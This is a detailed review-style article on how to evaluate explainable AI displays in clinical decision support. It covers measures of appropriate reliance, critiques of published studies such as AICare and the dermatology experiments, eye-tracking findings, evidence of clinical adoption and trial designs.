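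Comparing two formats with as many as 74 nurses costs too much for most design decisions, such as choosing a bar color. If one format has an obvious fault, the team should fix that first. A comparison is worthwhile when both formats have passed formative testing, the choice could affect patients or many hospitals, and reversing it later would be expensive. It also makes sense when a team wants to publish a general claim, such as that clinicians do better with text than with charts.

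Barbu and colleagues cite a comparison on this scale, in which 63 surgeons and physicians considered which blood products to prescribe before an operation. They rated explanations written for clinicians higher than raw SHAP charts for acceptance, trust and usability. Barbu and colleagues' summary doesn't give the size of these differences, so it is unclear whether the improvement justifies the effort of producing such explanations. The result is consistent with complaints about SHAP charts in smaller studies.

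A friendlier explanation may differ in content as well as format, so a result like this can have two causes. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) separated the two in experiments with members of the public and medical students. Participants reported better understanding and more trust with a method called Occlusion-1 than with SHAP. Once the researchers took format into account, Occlusion-1 had an advantage only when it was shown as text and SHAP as a chart. Participants therefore seem to have mainly preferred text. A team that compared only those two versions might have replaced its explanation method when it only needed to change the format.

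The best design may also combine several formats. Haas and colleagues recommend showing SHAP bars by default and letting clinicians open what-if scenarios and, where appropriate, rules with one click. For their tool, comparing this layered display with SHAP alone would be more useful than comparing the three formats with each other.

Ratings are a poor main outcome for such an expensive study. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed two drugs in 16 trials. Depending on the trial, they saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a feature importance explanation. The explanation did not influence prescriptions more than the AI suggestion alone, and doctors who called it useful were no more likely to have been influenced by it. A comparison of formats should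 therefore record what clinicians decide, including when the AI is wrong, and the team should choose that outcome before the first session.

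## Finding out whether explanations improve decisions

Suppose the 71-year-old woman's risk score has dropped below the alert threshold because an opioid has slowed her breathing into the normal range. The chart accurately shows how the model calculated the score, including that her breathing rate lowered it. A nurse reads every bar correctly, likes the chart and decides not to call a doctor. But the chart doesn't show the opioid's role, because the model has no data on the drug. The chart may even make the nurse's decision worse, since normal breathing seems like a good medical reason not to worry.

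An explanation can make no difference because a nurse would have made the same decision without it. To find out what effect it has, researchers have to record nurses' decisions and sort them by whether the AI was right.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it fully, researchers need three facts about each case: the clinician's first decision, the AI's advice and the clinician's final decision. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, use the last two measures in this table:

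| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right | Share of these cases in which the final decision is correct |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Share of these cases in which the final decision is correct |
| Relative AI reliance | When the clinician is wrong at first and the AI is right, how often the clinician switches to the right answer |
| Relative self-reliance | When the clinician is right at first and the AI is wrong, how often the clinician keeps the right answer |

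Papers use different names for the same behavior. Correcting a mistake by following good advice, for example, is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) shows. A team should therefore publish the counts of each behavior as well as the labels.

In a hypothetical study, ten nurses each decide whether to call a doctor for ten patients, first on their own and then with an AI's advice. Ten similar nurses do the same, but their advice comes with an explanation. The AI is right about eight of the ten patients. Before seeing any advice, each group makes 60 of 80 decisions correctly for the patients the AI is right about, and 14 of 20 for those it is wrong about.

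| Result | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Correct overall | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Correct when the AI is right | 64 of 80 (80%) | 70 of 80 (88%) |
| Correct when the AI is wrong | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 4 of 20 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Switched from right to wrong | 2 of 14 (14%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |

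The explanation raises trust and makes the nurses more willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging when they should. Overall accuracy is unchanged. Nurses who see the explanation follow the AI in 14 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, compared with 8 without the explanation. Relative AI reliance rises from 20% to 50%, while relative self-reliance falls from 86% to 43%.

The explanation leaves overall accuracy unchanged here only because the AI is right 80% of the time. If the nurses behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the explanation would raise their accuracy from 79% to 85%. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 72% to about 65%. Researchers can therefore make the same explanation look helpful or harmful by choosing how many wrong predictions to include.

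Experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely than feature-based explanations did to adopt correct advice, but less likely to keep their own correct answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when given explanations and 40.0% when not, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

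Asking for a first decision can itself change behavior, because a nurse who has committed to an answer may defend it. On a ward where the score appears before anyone has examined the patient, over-reliance could be worse than in the study.

### Sixteen clinicians and AICare

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a tool that predicts risk for two groups of patients. It estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year, or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth before 37 weeks. AICare plots the risk over successive visits, lists the factors behind the latest prediction, compares the patient's values with those of other patients, and adds a summary written by a language model.

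The 16 participants, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics, ranged from medical students to chief physicians and included two nurses. Each assessed ten real past patients, five with AICare and five with a plain summary of the same records. Nine people started with AICare and seven without it.

| Measure | Without AICare | With AICare | People | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 | 16 | 0.023 |
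| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 | 16 | 0.018 |
| Seconds per case | 113 | 118 | 12 | 0.77 |
| Correct assessments | 62.5% | 72.5% | 8 | 0.62 |

Participants gave AICare a fairly high trust rating of 5.18 out of 7, but its System Usability Scale score was 63.9, below the usual average of 68. Several found the risk plot messy when it showed many indicators at once. The interviews also revealed fixable faults. For example, one chief physician noticed that the written summary flagged digestive disease when the record showed none.

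Zhu and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable with and without AICare. They measured it only for the eight participants at one hospital, who got 25 of 40 assessments right without the tool and 29 of 40 with it. If each person's two scores were unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −20 to +40 percentage points. That range is too wide to show either that accuracy stayed the same or that it improved.

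The way the researchers scored accuracy adds more noise. An assessment counted as correct if the clinician put the risk above 50% for a patient who died or below 50% for one who survived, so a sound estimate of 30% counted as an error whenever the patient died. The number of deaths is also unclear, because the paper's accuracy figures for the model imply three among this hospital's ten patients, but its description of the cases lists five.

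The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations either, since the plain summary contained neither a prediction nor an explanation. A risk score alone might have raised confidence just as much. The researchers deliberately included patients for whom the model was wrong, but they don't report accuracy separately for those cases. That breakdown could have shown whether anyone made an error by following the model.

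### Juniors, seniors and confidence

Zhu and colleagues claim that junior and senior clinicians used AICare differently. In screen recordings, seniors pointed at moments on the risk curve an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for juniors, and moved between past trends and current values 1.69 times, compared with 0.40. Seniors took longer with AICare than without it (132 seconds per case instead of 114) and juniors took less time (75 instead of 111), but neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors challenged the AI's logic while juniors used the AI as a scaffold for their own analysis, and they warn that juniors might accept its output passively.

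The accuracy results seem to fit this account, since the five seniors improved from 56% to 80% while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%. But the juniors' drop was only two decisions, from 11 correct out of 15 to 9. The participant counts also imply that the recordings and the accuracy results cover the same three juniors. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years of experience, yet its participant list shows only one such person at that hospital. The others had at least six years, so the contrast could reflect profession or individual habits as much as seniority. The effect of seniority is a good hypothesis to test in a larger study.

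The rise in confidence is better supported, but its value depends on how confident people were before and which decisions they became surer of. Suppose a physician is right about 70% of patients with or without a tool. If the physician's confidence rises from 50% to 70%, it now matches their accuracy. If it rises from 70% to 90%, the physician may skip a useful test or not ask a colleague. A rise in average confidence can also be good if people become surer of their correct decisions and less sure of their mistakes.

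AICare's participants rated their confidence after every case, so the researchers could have compared the ratings for correct and incorrect assessments. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to participants' ability to check the AI's evidence against their own reasoning. That may be true, but agreeing with the model can reassure clinicians even when both make the same mistake. A lower workload is an improvement if people spend less time searching through tables, but it could also mean that they are checking less.

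### Larger experiments

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) is the most direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one (McKnight's Senior Living). The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone (The Hospitalist).

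Patient Safety Learning's 2023 summary reports that accuracy with the standard predictions and explanations was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With the biased predictions, it fell by 11.3 points, and the explanations did not prevent the harm. The 4.4-point gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation, so it does not show that the explanation helped.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of explanation with a plain prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 skin images as melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Participants were randomly assigned to see either the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or those plus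 a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an old language model.

AI raised their accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, and the written explanations seemed to help most. Separating the cases by whether the AI was right gives a less reassuring picture:

| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
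| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Compared with the plain prediction, the written explanation raised performance by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the written explanation would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

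In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the most likely diagnoses for 12 images of skin conditions. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the plain prediction and 17.7 with the written explanation. Zewe's MIT article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

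Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which they interpret as resilience. However, a wrong prediction can lower accuracy only when the physician would otherwise have been right. The AI was wrong in roughly 380 of the physicians' cases. If their first choice was correct in 11.5% of those cases too, the AI could have misled them in only about 44. A comparison with 320 medical students partly addresses this problem, because the students did the same difficult task and relied on the AI more.

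It also mattered whether physicians saw the AI's output before or after forming their own opinion. When they saw it first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose most with written explanations, by 19 points. The researchers call these physicians "deferential", but a physician who ignored the AI and gave a different wrong diagnosis could also be counted as deferential. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, but Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

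The written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). This held even when the AI was wrong. For lay people, the explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy when the AI was wrong. The same text may therefore help physicians recognize when they could be mistaken but make this harder for patients. All participants judged images without a medical history or an examination, so the results may differ in a clinic.

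Clinicians can rely too little on AI advice as well as too much. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, before and after AI advice. When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%) and switched to the wrong one in the other 82. The net gain was 57 correct answers out of 5,352, or about one percentage point. A team that looked only for over-reliance would have missed the 1,245 cases in which dermatologists did not accept the AI's correct answer.

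This study varied whether the advice was right, not how the system explained it, but it helps show how closely trust ratings relate to reliance. Dermatologists who trusted the system more relied on it more, and experienced ones relied on it less. According to Barbu and colleagues' summary, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance.

### Where clinicians look

Eye tracking records where people look, which they may not remember or report accurately. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 19 intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses during a sepsis simulation like the one Festor and colleagues used. A single screen showed the AI recommendation and four explanations of it.

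Physicians' gaze rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation. Physicians looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference too small to interpret with so few people. So they apparently noticed something was wrong, but there is no good evidence that they turned to the explanations to find out what. Festor and colleagues report the same pattern, but the two papers share authors and a set-up, so this is not independent confirmation.

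The physicians rated the explanations in general at 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They rated the examples from training data lowest, at 1.4, yet looked at them the most relative to their size on the screen. People may look at a display for a long time because it is confusing. Researchers can't tell from usefulness ratings how much physicians used an explanation, or from gaze whether they understood it.

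An explanation may help more if it prompts people to check the evidence again. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and physicians to look for fluid around the lungs in 24 chest X-rays. The AI was wrong about six of them. Half of the participants could open a card that told them which part of the X-ray to check and what sign to look for, but gave no further verdict from the AI.

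When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card moved their gaze between the AI's advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They looked at the X-ray for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the other group. They accepted the wrong advice without any recorded check in 31.0% of these cases, compared with 37.5% for the other group. This last comparison slightly favors the card because opening it counted as a check, and the other group had no card to open.

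The effect on decisions was small. People with the card rejected wrong advice 56.5% of the time, compared with 51.2% for those without it, a difference of about nine decisions out of 168 in each group. Han and colleagues show that a design can encourage checking when it matters, which is a reasonable goal for a formative study, but they do not claim that the card improved accuracy.

### When explanations helped

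Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that dermatologists were more accurate with AI explanations than with AI predictions alone. They trained a model to recognize the features that dermatologists use to tell melanoma from a mole, so it could name a feature and mark where it appeared. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with predictions alone and later with predictions and explanations. Their accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

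The average gain with explanations was less than half an additional correct image per dermatologist. Although 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations second, with the same images as before, so practice could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians rarely remember individual medical images, but showing the explanations first to half of the dermatologists would have been a better safeguard.

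The team's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found higher trust and confidence with explanations but no significant gain in accuracy. The new version used a better model and showed only the explanation to which the model assigned the highest certainty, instead of all of them. Participants also no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. Any of these changes could explain the improvement, but removing weak explanations is a change that usability testing can suggest.

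In other studies, most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction, and explanations added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants detected many more infections with AI than with a clinical rule. But those who saw feature contributions or similar cases did about as well as those who saw only figures on the model's general performance.

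Explanations can improve decisions, but the gains so far are small and depend on the task, the users and the model. Researchers are more likely to find a benefit when the explanation gives clinicians something they can check themselves, such as a visible feature of a mole. A SHAP bar for breathing rate offers less to check, because a nurse already knows the breathing rate and can't see whether the model is right to weigh it so heavily.

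### What a small session can still catch

Researchers who run small studies can fairly say they did not set out to measure accuracy. Barbu and colleagues call their five-person comparison exploratory and formative, and treat its numbers as suggesting a direction, not as statistical tests. This is a good reason not to criticize such a study for lacking statistical significance, but it also means nobody should cite the study as evidence that an explanation makes decisions safer.

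The reply does not justify leaving out wrong predictions. Five people are too few to estimate how often clinicians follow an error, but they are enough to see it happen and ask why. If the test cases include an error, a team can watch for several warning signs:

| Warning sign | How to make it visible |
|---|---|
| A clinician gives up a correct decision after seeing a wrong prediction | Record a decision before and after the AI's output |
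| A clinician accepts a wrong prediction without looking at the patient's data | Record the screen and note what the clinician opens |
| A clinician is as sure of wrong decisions as of right ones | Ask for confidence after every case |
| A clinician finds a scrambled explanation convincing | Shuffle the explanation in one case |
| A clinician credits the wrong part of the system with the prediction | Ask what produced the number |

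Shuffling an explanation is a test that is easy to run, but few teams use it. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers randomly reassigned contributions to different features in ten cases without telling the clinicians. Experts first made sure that none of the shuffled explanations resembled a rare but plausible situation. For the 71-year-old woman's original chart, a team could give the +11 for breathing rate to her normal heart rate and the −2 for heart rate to her fast breathing. The bars would still add up to 32%, so only someone who thought about their medical meaning would object. A nurse who calls this chart clear and helpful is probably not using the explanation to check the prediction. The moderator should tell participants about the shuffling at the end of the session.

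The last sign in the table matters most when a language model writes or delivers the explanation. In the Tartu study, for example, one participant mistook the chat model for the heart disease classifier. Barbu and colleagues link this mistake to the risk that fluent answers hide the limits of the underlying model.

If three of five nurses follow a planted error, the team has found a serious problem and should look for its cause in the recordings. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 52%. Measuring a change in that rate takes a much larger study. In the invented table, nurses followed 70% of wrong predictions with the explanation and 40% without it. To detect that effect, researchers would need about 40 independent decisions with a wrong prediction in each group. To detect a difference as small as the one Han and colleagues saw, they would need nearly 1,400.

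## What counts as evidence of clinical adoption

An explanation display can improve decisions only if clinicians use it at work. Clinical adoption means sustained use of a system in routine care. Researchers can't observe this in a usability session, because they have set aside the time, opened the software and chosen the patients. Reports of small studies often combine five claims about adoption that need different evidence.

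| Claim | What to measure | Study that could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians say they would use it | Answers from typical users who have tried it | Survey or interviews after a task-based session |
| They start using it | Share of eligible staff who use it in the first weeks | Live deployment with usage logs |
| They keep using it | Use by the same staff, per eligible patient, after 6 to 12 months | Long-term log study, with observation on the ward |
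| They open the explanations | Openings per prediction shown | Separate logging of the explanation view |
| Patients benefit | Outcomes with and without the system | Randomized trial, or a well-controlled before-and-after study |

None of these claims implies the next. Staff may use a risk score every day despite disliking it, because their hospital requires it. Patients can benefit from a score even if nobody opens its explanation, and an explanation may be popular without helping them.

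### Why stated intentions predict use poorly

Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues (2006), in *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, reviewed ten studies of 1,623 health professionals that measured an intention and later the matching behavior. When clinicians reported their own behavior, intention explained 15% to 40% of the variation in it. When researchers observed the behavior or took it from records, the median correlation with intention was 0.14, equivalent to about 2% of the variation.

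In one of the ten studies, nurses' intentions correlated at 0.39 with the hand hygiene they reported and at 0.09 with what observers saw. People may report behavior that fits their intentions, which would make self-reported use look better than it is.

Poor measurement could also explain some of the gap between intention and behavior, since a nurse may teach a patient something without recording it. Eccles and colleagues still consider intention a valid stand-in for behavior when developing ways to change clinical practice. That is reasonable for an early comparison of two training programs, but much less so for predicting whether a ward will use new software, which none of the ten studies examined.

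Intentions can also change once people try a tool. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from scans with an AI's help. Their average rating of their comfort with using such algorithms in practice fell from 4.30 out of 5 before the study to 3.50 afterwards (p = 0.046). A survey of people who had only seen a demonstration would not have measured this drop.

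Even if one clinician firmly intends to use a tool, its use in a hospital depends on many people. Suppose a nurse wants to use the 71-year-old woman's risk display, but it runs outside the patient record. If logging in and finding a patient takes 30 seconds, checking six patients twice a shift takes six minutes. A junior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) said that the tools clinicians actually use "require the least amount of effort". Six of the ten oncologists in Madrid could not see their tool fitting into the working day.

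Liability can discourage use, an effect that simulated cases do not reproduce. A nurse may have to justify overriding a high score if the patient deteriorates, or following a score that turns out to be wrong. If the hospital has no policy on who is responsible for these decisions, some staff may prefer not to open the display.

Nurses usually don't choose the software they use. Managers decide whether to buy it, and the IT department decides where it appears in the patient record. Even if every study participant liked a display, managers may reject it because of its price or because the hospital already pays for a similar product. A team that wants to know whether a hospital will adopt its tool therefore has to interview managers and IT staff as well as future users.

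### A delirium predictor after seven months

Ease of use and actual use can diverge widely, as they did at one Austrian hospital. In *Technology Acceptance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Delirium*, Jauk, Kramer and colleagues (2021) studied a live system there that estimates each new patient's risk of delirium, a state of acute confusion. An icon in the hospital's record system shows the patient's risk group. Clicking it opens an explanation with the patient's diagnoses, laboratory results and other predictors, ranked by known risk factors and by their effect on the prediction.

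Seven months after the launch, 37 nurses and 10 physicians completed a questionnaire. Only three of the 47 said the information was not understandable, and 42 said the system did not increase their workload. Yet only 13 (28%) used it regularly, and median use was three times a month. Nine said they considered its output in their clinical decisions.

Better labels would probably not have closed this gap. Eighteen respondents had not managed to fit the system into their routine, and 14 felt underprepared when it was introduced. Seventeen said it helped with their own work, while 15 said it did not.

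A separate group of senior physicians and ward nurses, nominated by their department heads, was much more enthusiastic. One member said the system had "almost 100 % accuracy", although the model had identified only 74% of delirium patients in the pilot. The group helped improve the display by pointing out that the risk percentages were unclear, and the developers replaced them with a bar showing where the patient falls within three risk categories. But if Jauk and colleagues had asked only this group, they would have missed the low use among other staff.

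The 28% is uncertain. About half of the staff who received a questionnaire returned it, and people who like a system may be more willing to respond. The figures come from memory rather than logs, and some respondents may have counted a glance at the icon as use. Three times a month could also be appropriate for a nurse who rarely sees a high-risk patient. To judge that, researchers would need to know how many such patients each person cared for.

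### What usage logs can count

Usage logs don't depend on memory, and they can distinguish initial use from continued use. *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice*, a review of displays that show clinicians data about their own practice, describes one trial in which 40 people opened a dashboard 104 times in February, but only 30 people opened it in April, 55 times in total. A report published in March would have missed this decline and overstated adoption. These dashboards did not use AI, but a new AI risk display could lose users in the same way.

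Counts of how often staff open an explanation need a denominator, such as the number of alerts. For example, a ward's system might raise 600 alerts in its first month, and staff might open the explanation 180 times. In the sixth month, after the team has raised the alert threshold, there might be 200 alerts and 80 openings. Openings would have fallen by more than half, but openings per alert would have risen from 30% to 40%.

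*A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports that, during three weeks in 2020, the record system displayed the model's scores in 1,122 patient lists and staff opened a summary report on an individual patient 3,374 times. After the team publicized the score, list views tended to rise and report openings tended to fall. The paper suggests that report openings fell because the hospital had fewer COVID-19 patients. Measuring openings per patient could have tested this explanation.

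These figures also don't measure how often doctors opened an explanation. The summary report contained other patient data, so a doctor may have opened it without looking at the score. Published figures on how often clinicians open an explanation in routine care are hard to find, partly because so few studies reach routine care. Only two of the 20 studies reviewed in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* showed clinical users an explanation, and none tested whether users understood it or whether it changed their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of sepsis models, included 64 studies that reported an explanation method, but few connected its output to clinicians' behavior or to use in a live workflow.

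A team can collect the missing figures by logging each time the system shows a prediction and each time someone opens its explanation, along with the user's role, the score and the time. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, examined whether record-system logs could also show what primary care physicians do after opening an alert. For the woman's display, the team could check whether a nurse who opens the chart then enters new vital signs or pages a doctor.

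Clinicians can click on a chart without reading it, and a chart that is always visible produces no clicks. Some nurses may also open the chart only for patients they are already worried about, and they would page a doctor more often for those patients even if the chart had no effect. In a similar comparison from the dashboard review, the 28% of clinicians who used one dashboard had a prescribing rate of 42% for acute respiratory infections, compared with 50% in a control group. Clinicians who chose to look at their own data may already have been more careful prescribers.

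### Whether explanations matter less with familiarity

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They conclude that explanations help establish trust in a new AI tool but become less important as clinicians gain experience with it. If they are right, a drop in how often clinicians open explanations after a few months could be a sign of success.

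The interviews took place between February and July 2024 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Participants looked at a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, they saw explanations from two methods that differed either in which factors mattered or in the order of those factors. The differences did not trouble most participants as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor pointed out that different pieces of evidence often lead to the same conclusion.

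Both predictions in this study were correct, but a clinician at the bedside doesn't know in advance whether an alert is accurate. The study could not test whether conflicting explanations might be a useful warning when the prediction is wrong. Rahman and colleagues recommend that future research include predictions that conflict with clinicians' expectations.

The conclusion that clinicians need fewer explanations as they become familiar with a system has weaker support. Eleven participants had used decision support without AI, and the other three had never used computer-based decision support. They could say how they expected their needs to change, but nobody had observed a change. Eleven said that trust would depend on factors such as repeated exposure and consistent performance, and two said that the need for explanations depends on a clinician's experience. Inferring a decline over time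 from these answers relies on an existing theory of trust, in which the usefulness people expect matters at first and the usefulness they have learned about matters later.

Clinical experience is also different from experience with a tool. A consultant who needs few explanations today may never have needed many, so comparing consultants with residents cannot show how one clinician's need for explanations changes over a year of using the tool.

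Interviews with people who have used a live system are better evidence because they can describe real alerts instead of imagining them. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with clinicians about CONCERN, an early warning system that two US hospitals had introduced on 8 pilot units and then 16 more. A single interview still relies on clinicians' memory of how they first felt about the system.

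*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of a system that predicts cerebral palsy in infants. Clinicians asked for less explanation than the developers had expected, and mainly used a graph of predictions for successive five-second windows. For one infant, the AI estimated a 76% risk while the clinicians judged the risk to be low, but they still took its prediction into account. One team member said that the output, rather than the explanation methods, had convinced the clinicians. But with each new version of the application, the clinicians also had new thoughts about what explanations they needed. If interest in explanations changes after a software update, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the update for the effect of familiarity.

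Researchers could measure how use changes with familiarity by following the same clinicians from their first day with the display and logging how many explanations they open per prediction. Wards should start in different months so that researchers can separate the effect of experience from those of winter, new staff or an update. Every few months, the clinicians should also work through simulated cases that include wrong predictions. If they open fewer explanations but still catch the errors, they probably need the explanations less, whereas catching fewer errors would mean that familiarity has made them complacent.

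### From a formative test to a trial

After formative testing, the usual next step is silent running, in which the model processes live data but clinicians do not see its output. The team can check whether data arrive on time, how the model handles missing values and how many alerts it would produce. In its pilot, the Austrian model identified 74% of the patients with delirium and correctly classified 82% of the others. If 5 in every 100 patients developed delirium, a model with this performance would flag about 21 patients, fewer than four of whom would have delirium.

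The software should also generate explanations during this phase, so that clinicians outside the care team can look for implausible ones. Silent running is the best time to measure accuracy, because once nurses can see the woman's 32% risk, they may call for help early and prevent the transfer to intensive care, which would make a good prediction look like a false alarm.

The next stage is an early live evaluation, in which a small group of clinicians uses the system for real patients under close supervision. Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for such studies, in 2022. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers following it should describe the users and their training, how the system fitted into the workflow, and how far users followed its recommendations. They should also report details including errors and malfunctions, usability, changes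 made to the system during the study, and any learning curve.

DECIDE-AI specifies what researchers should report but sets no standard for the results, so a study could follow it fully and report that nobody used the display. It would make sense for studies of explanation interfaces to also report how many explanations users opened and what users did when they disagreed with the AI. An early live evaluation can show that clinicians start using a tool and can reveal safety problems, but it is usually too small and short to show sustained use or patient benefit.

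A before-and-after study compares outcomes on the same wards before and after they introduce an explainable AI display. It is relatively easy to run, but the result can reflect anything else that changed at the same time. If a ward introduces the display in March, fewer patients may need intensive care because the winter infections are over. Comparison wards without the display help account for this, especially if the researchers have several measurements from before the launch.

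A cluster randomized trial assigns whole wards instead of individual patients. This suits a risk display because a nurse who learns something from one patient's chart may apply it to the next patient. The disadvantage is that patients on the same ward have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. Researchers account for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per ward, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar patients on the same ward are. With 200 patients per ward and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. A trial with 4,000 patients on 20 wards therefore provides about as much information as 1,340 independent patients.

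*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a trial of CONCERN, a system that relies on nurses observing patients more often and writing more about them when worried. Rossetti and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Among more than 60,000 hospital stays, the risk of death was about 36% lower on units with the system, while unexpected transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely. This is evidence that patients benefited from the system as a whole. To find out whether an explanation contributes to such a benefit, researchers would have to give some wards the score with an explanation and others the score alone.

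### The Swedish heart failure tool

The plan for a project in southern Sweden included several of these steps. *Machine Learning Model for Readmission Prediction of Patients With Heart Failure* (Nair, Lundgren and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that predicts whether a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days of discharge and uses SHAP to show the main reasons for each prediction.

The researchers first interviewed 12 people from different parts of the health service about what might help or hinder the tool's introduction. Four rounds of usability tests followed, with five, five, four and two clinicians. The first round raised doubts about who would use the tool and where, so the researchers went back to observing care and changed their definition of the target users. This shows that formative testing can correct more than the interface. However, three of the five people in the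 second round had also taken part in the first, so they were already familiar with the design.

For the next stage, the researchers planned a crossover experiment with six physicians and six nurses who had not helped design the tool. They would work in physician-nurse pairs, as they do when discharging patients. Each pair would decide what to do next for 20 past patients, 10 with the tool's output and 10 without it. A clinician in another room would supply more information from the records on request, so the researchers could learn what else clinicians need before they can decide.

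This design could show whether and how the tool changes decisions, but it could show little about patient benefit, since the patients' care was already over. Half of the 20 patients had been readmitted, compared with 21% in the full data set, so a high-risk prediction would be right more often in the experiment than on a ward. The researchers also planned to compare decision times while participants thought aloud, which tends to lengthen tasks. They acknowledged that they could not test the tool's effect on the workflow because it was not yet part of the record system.

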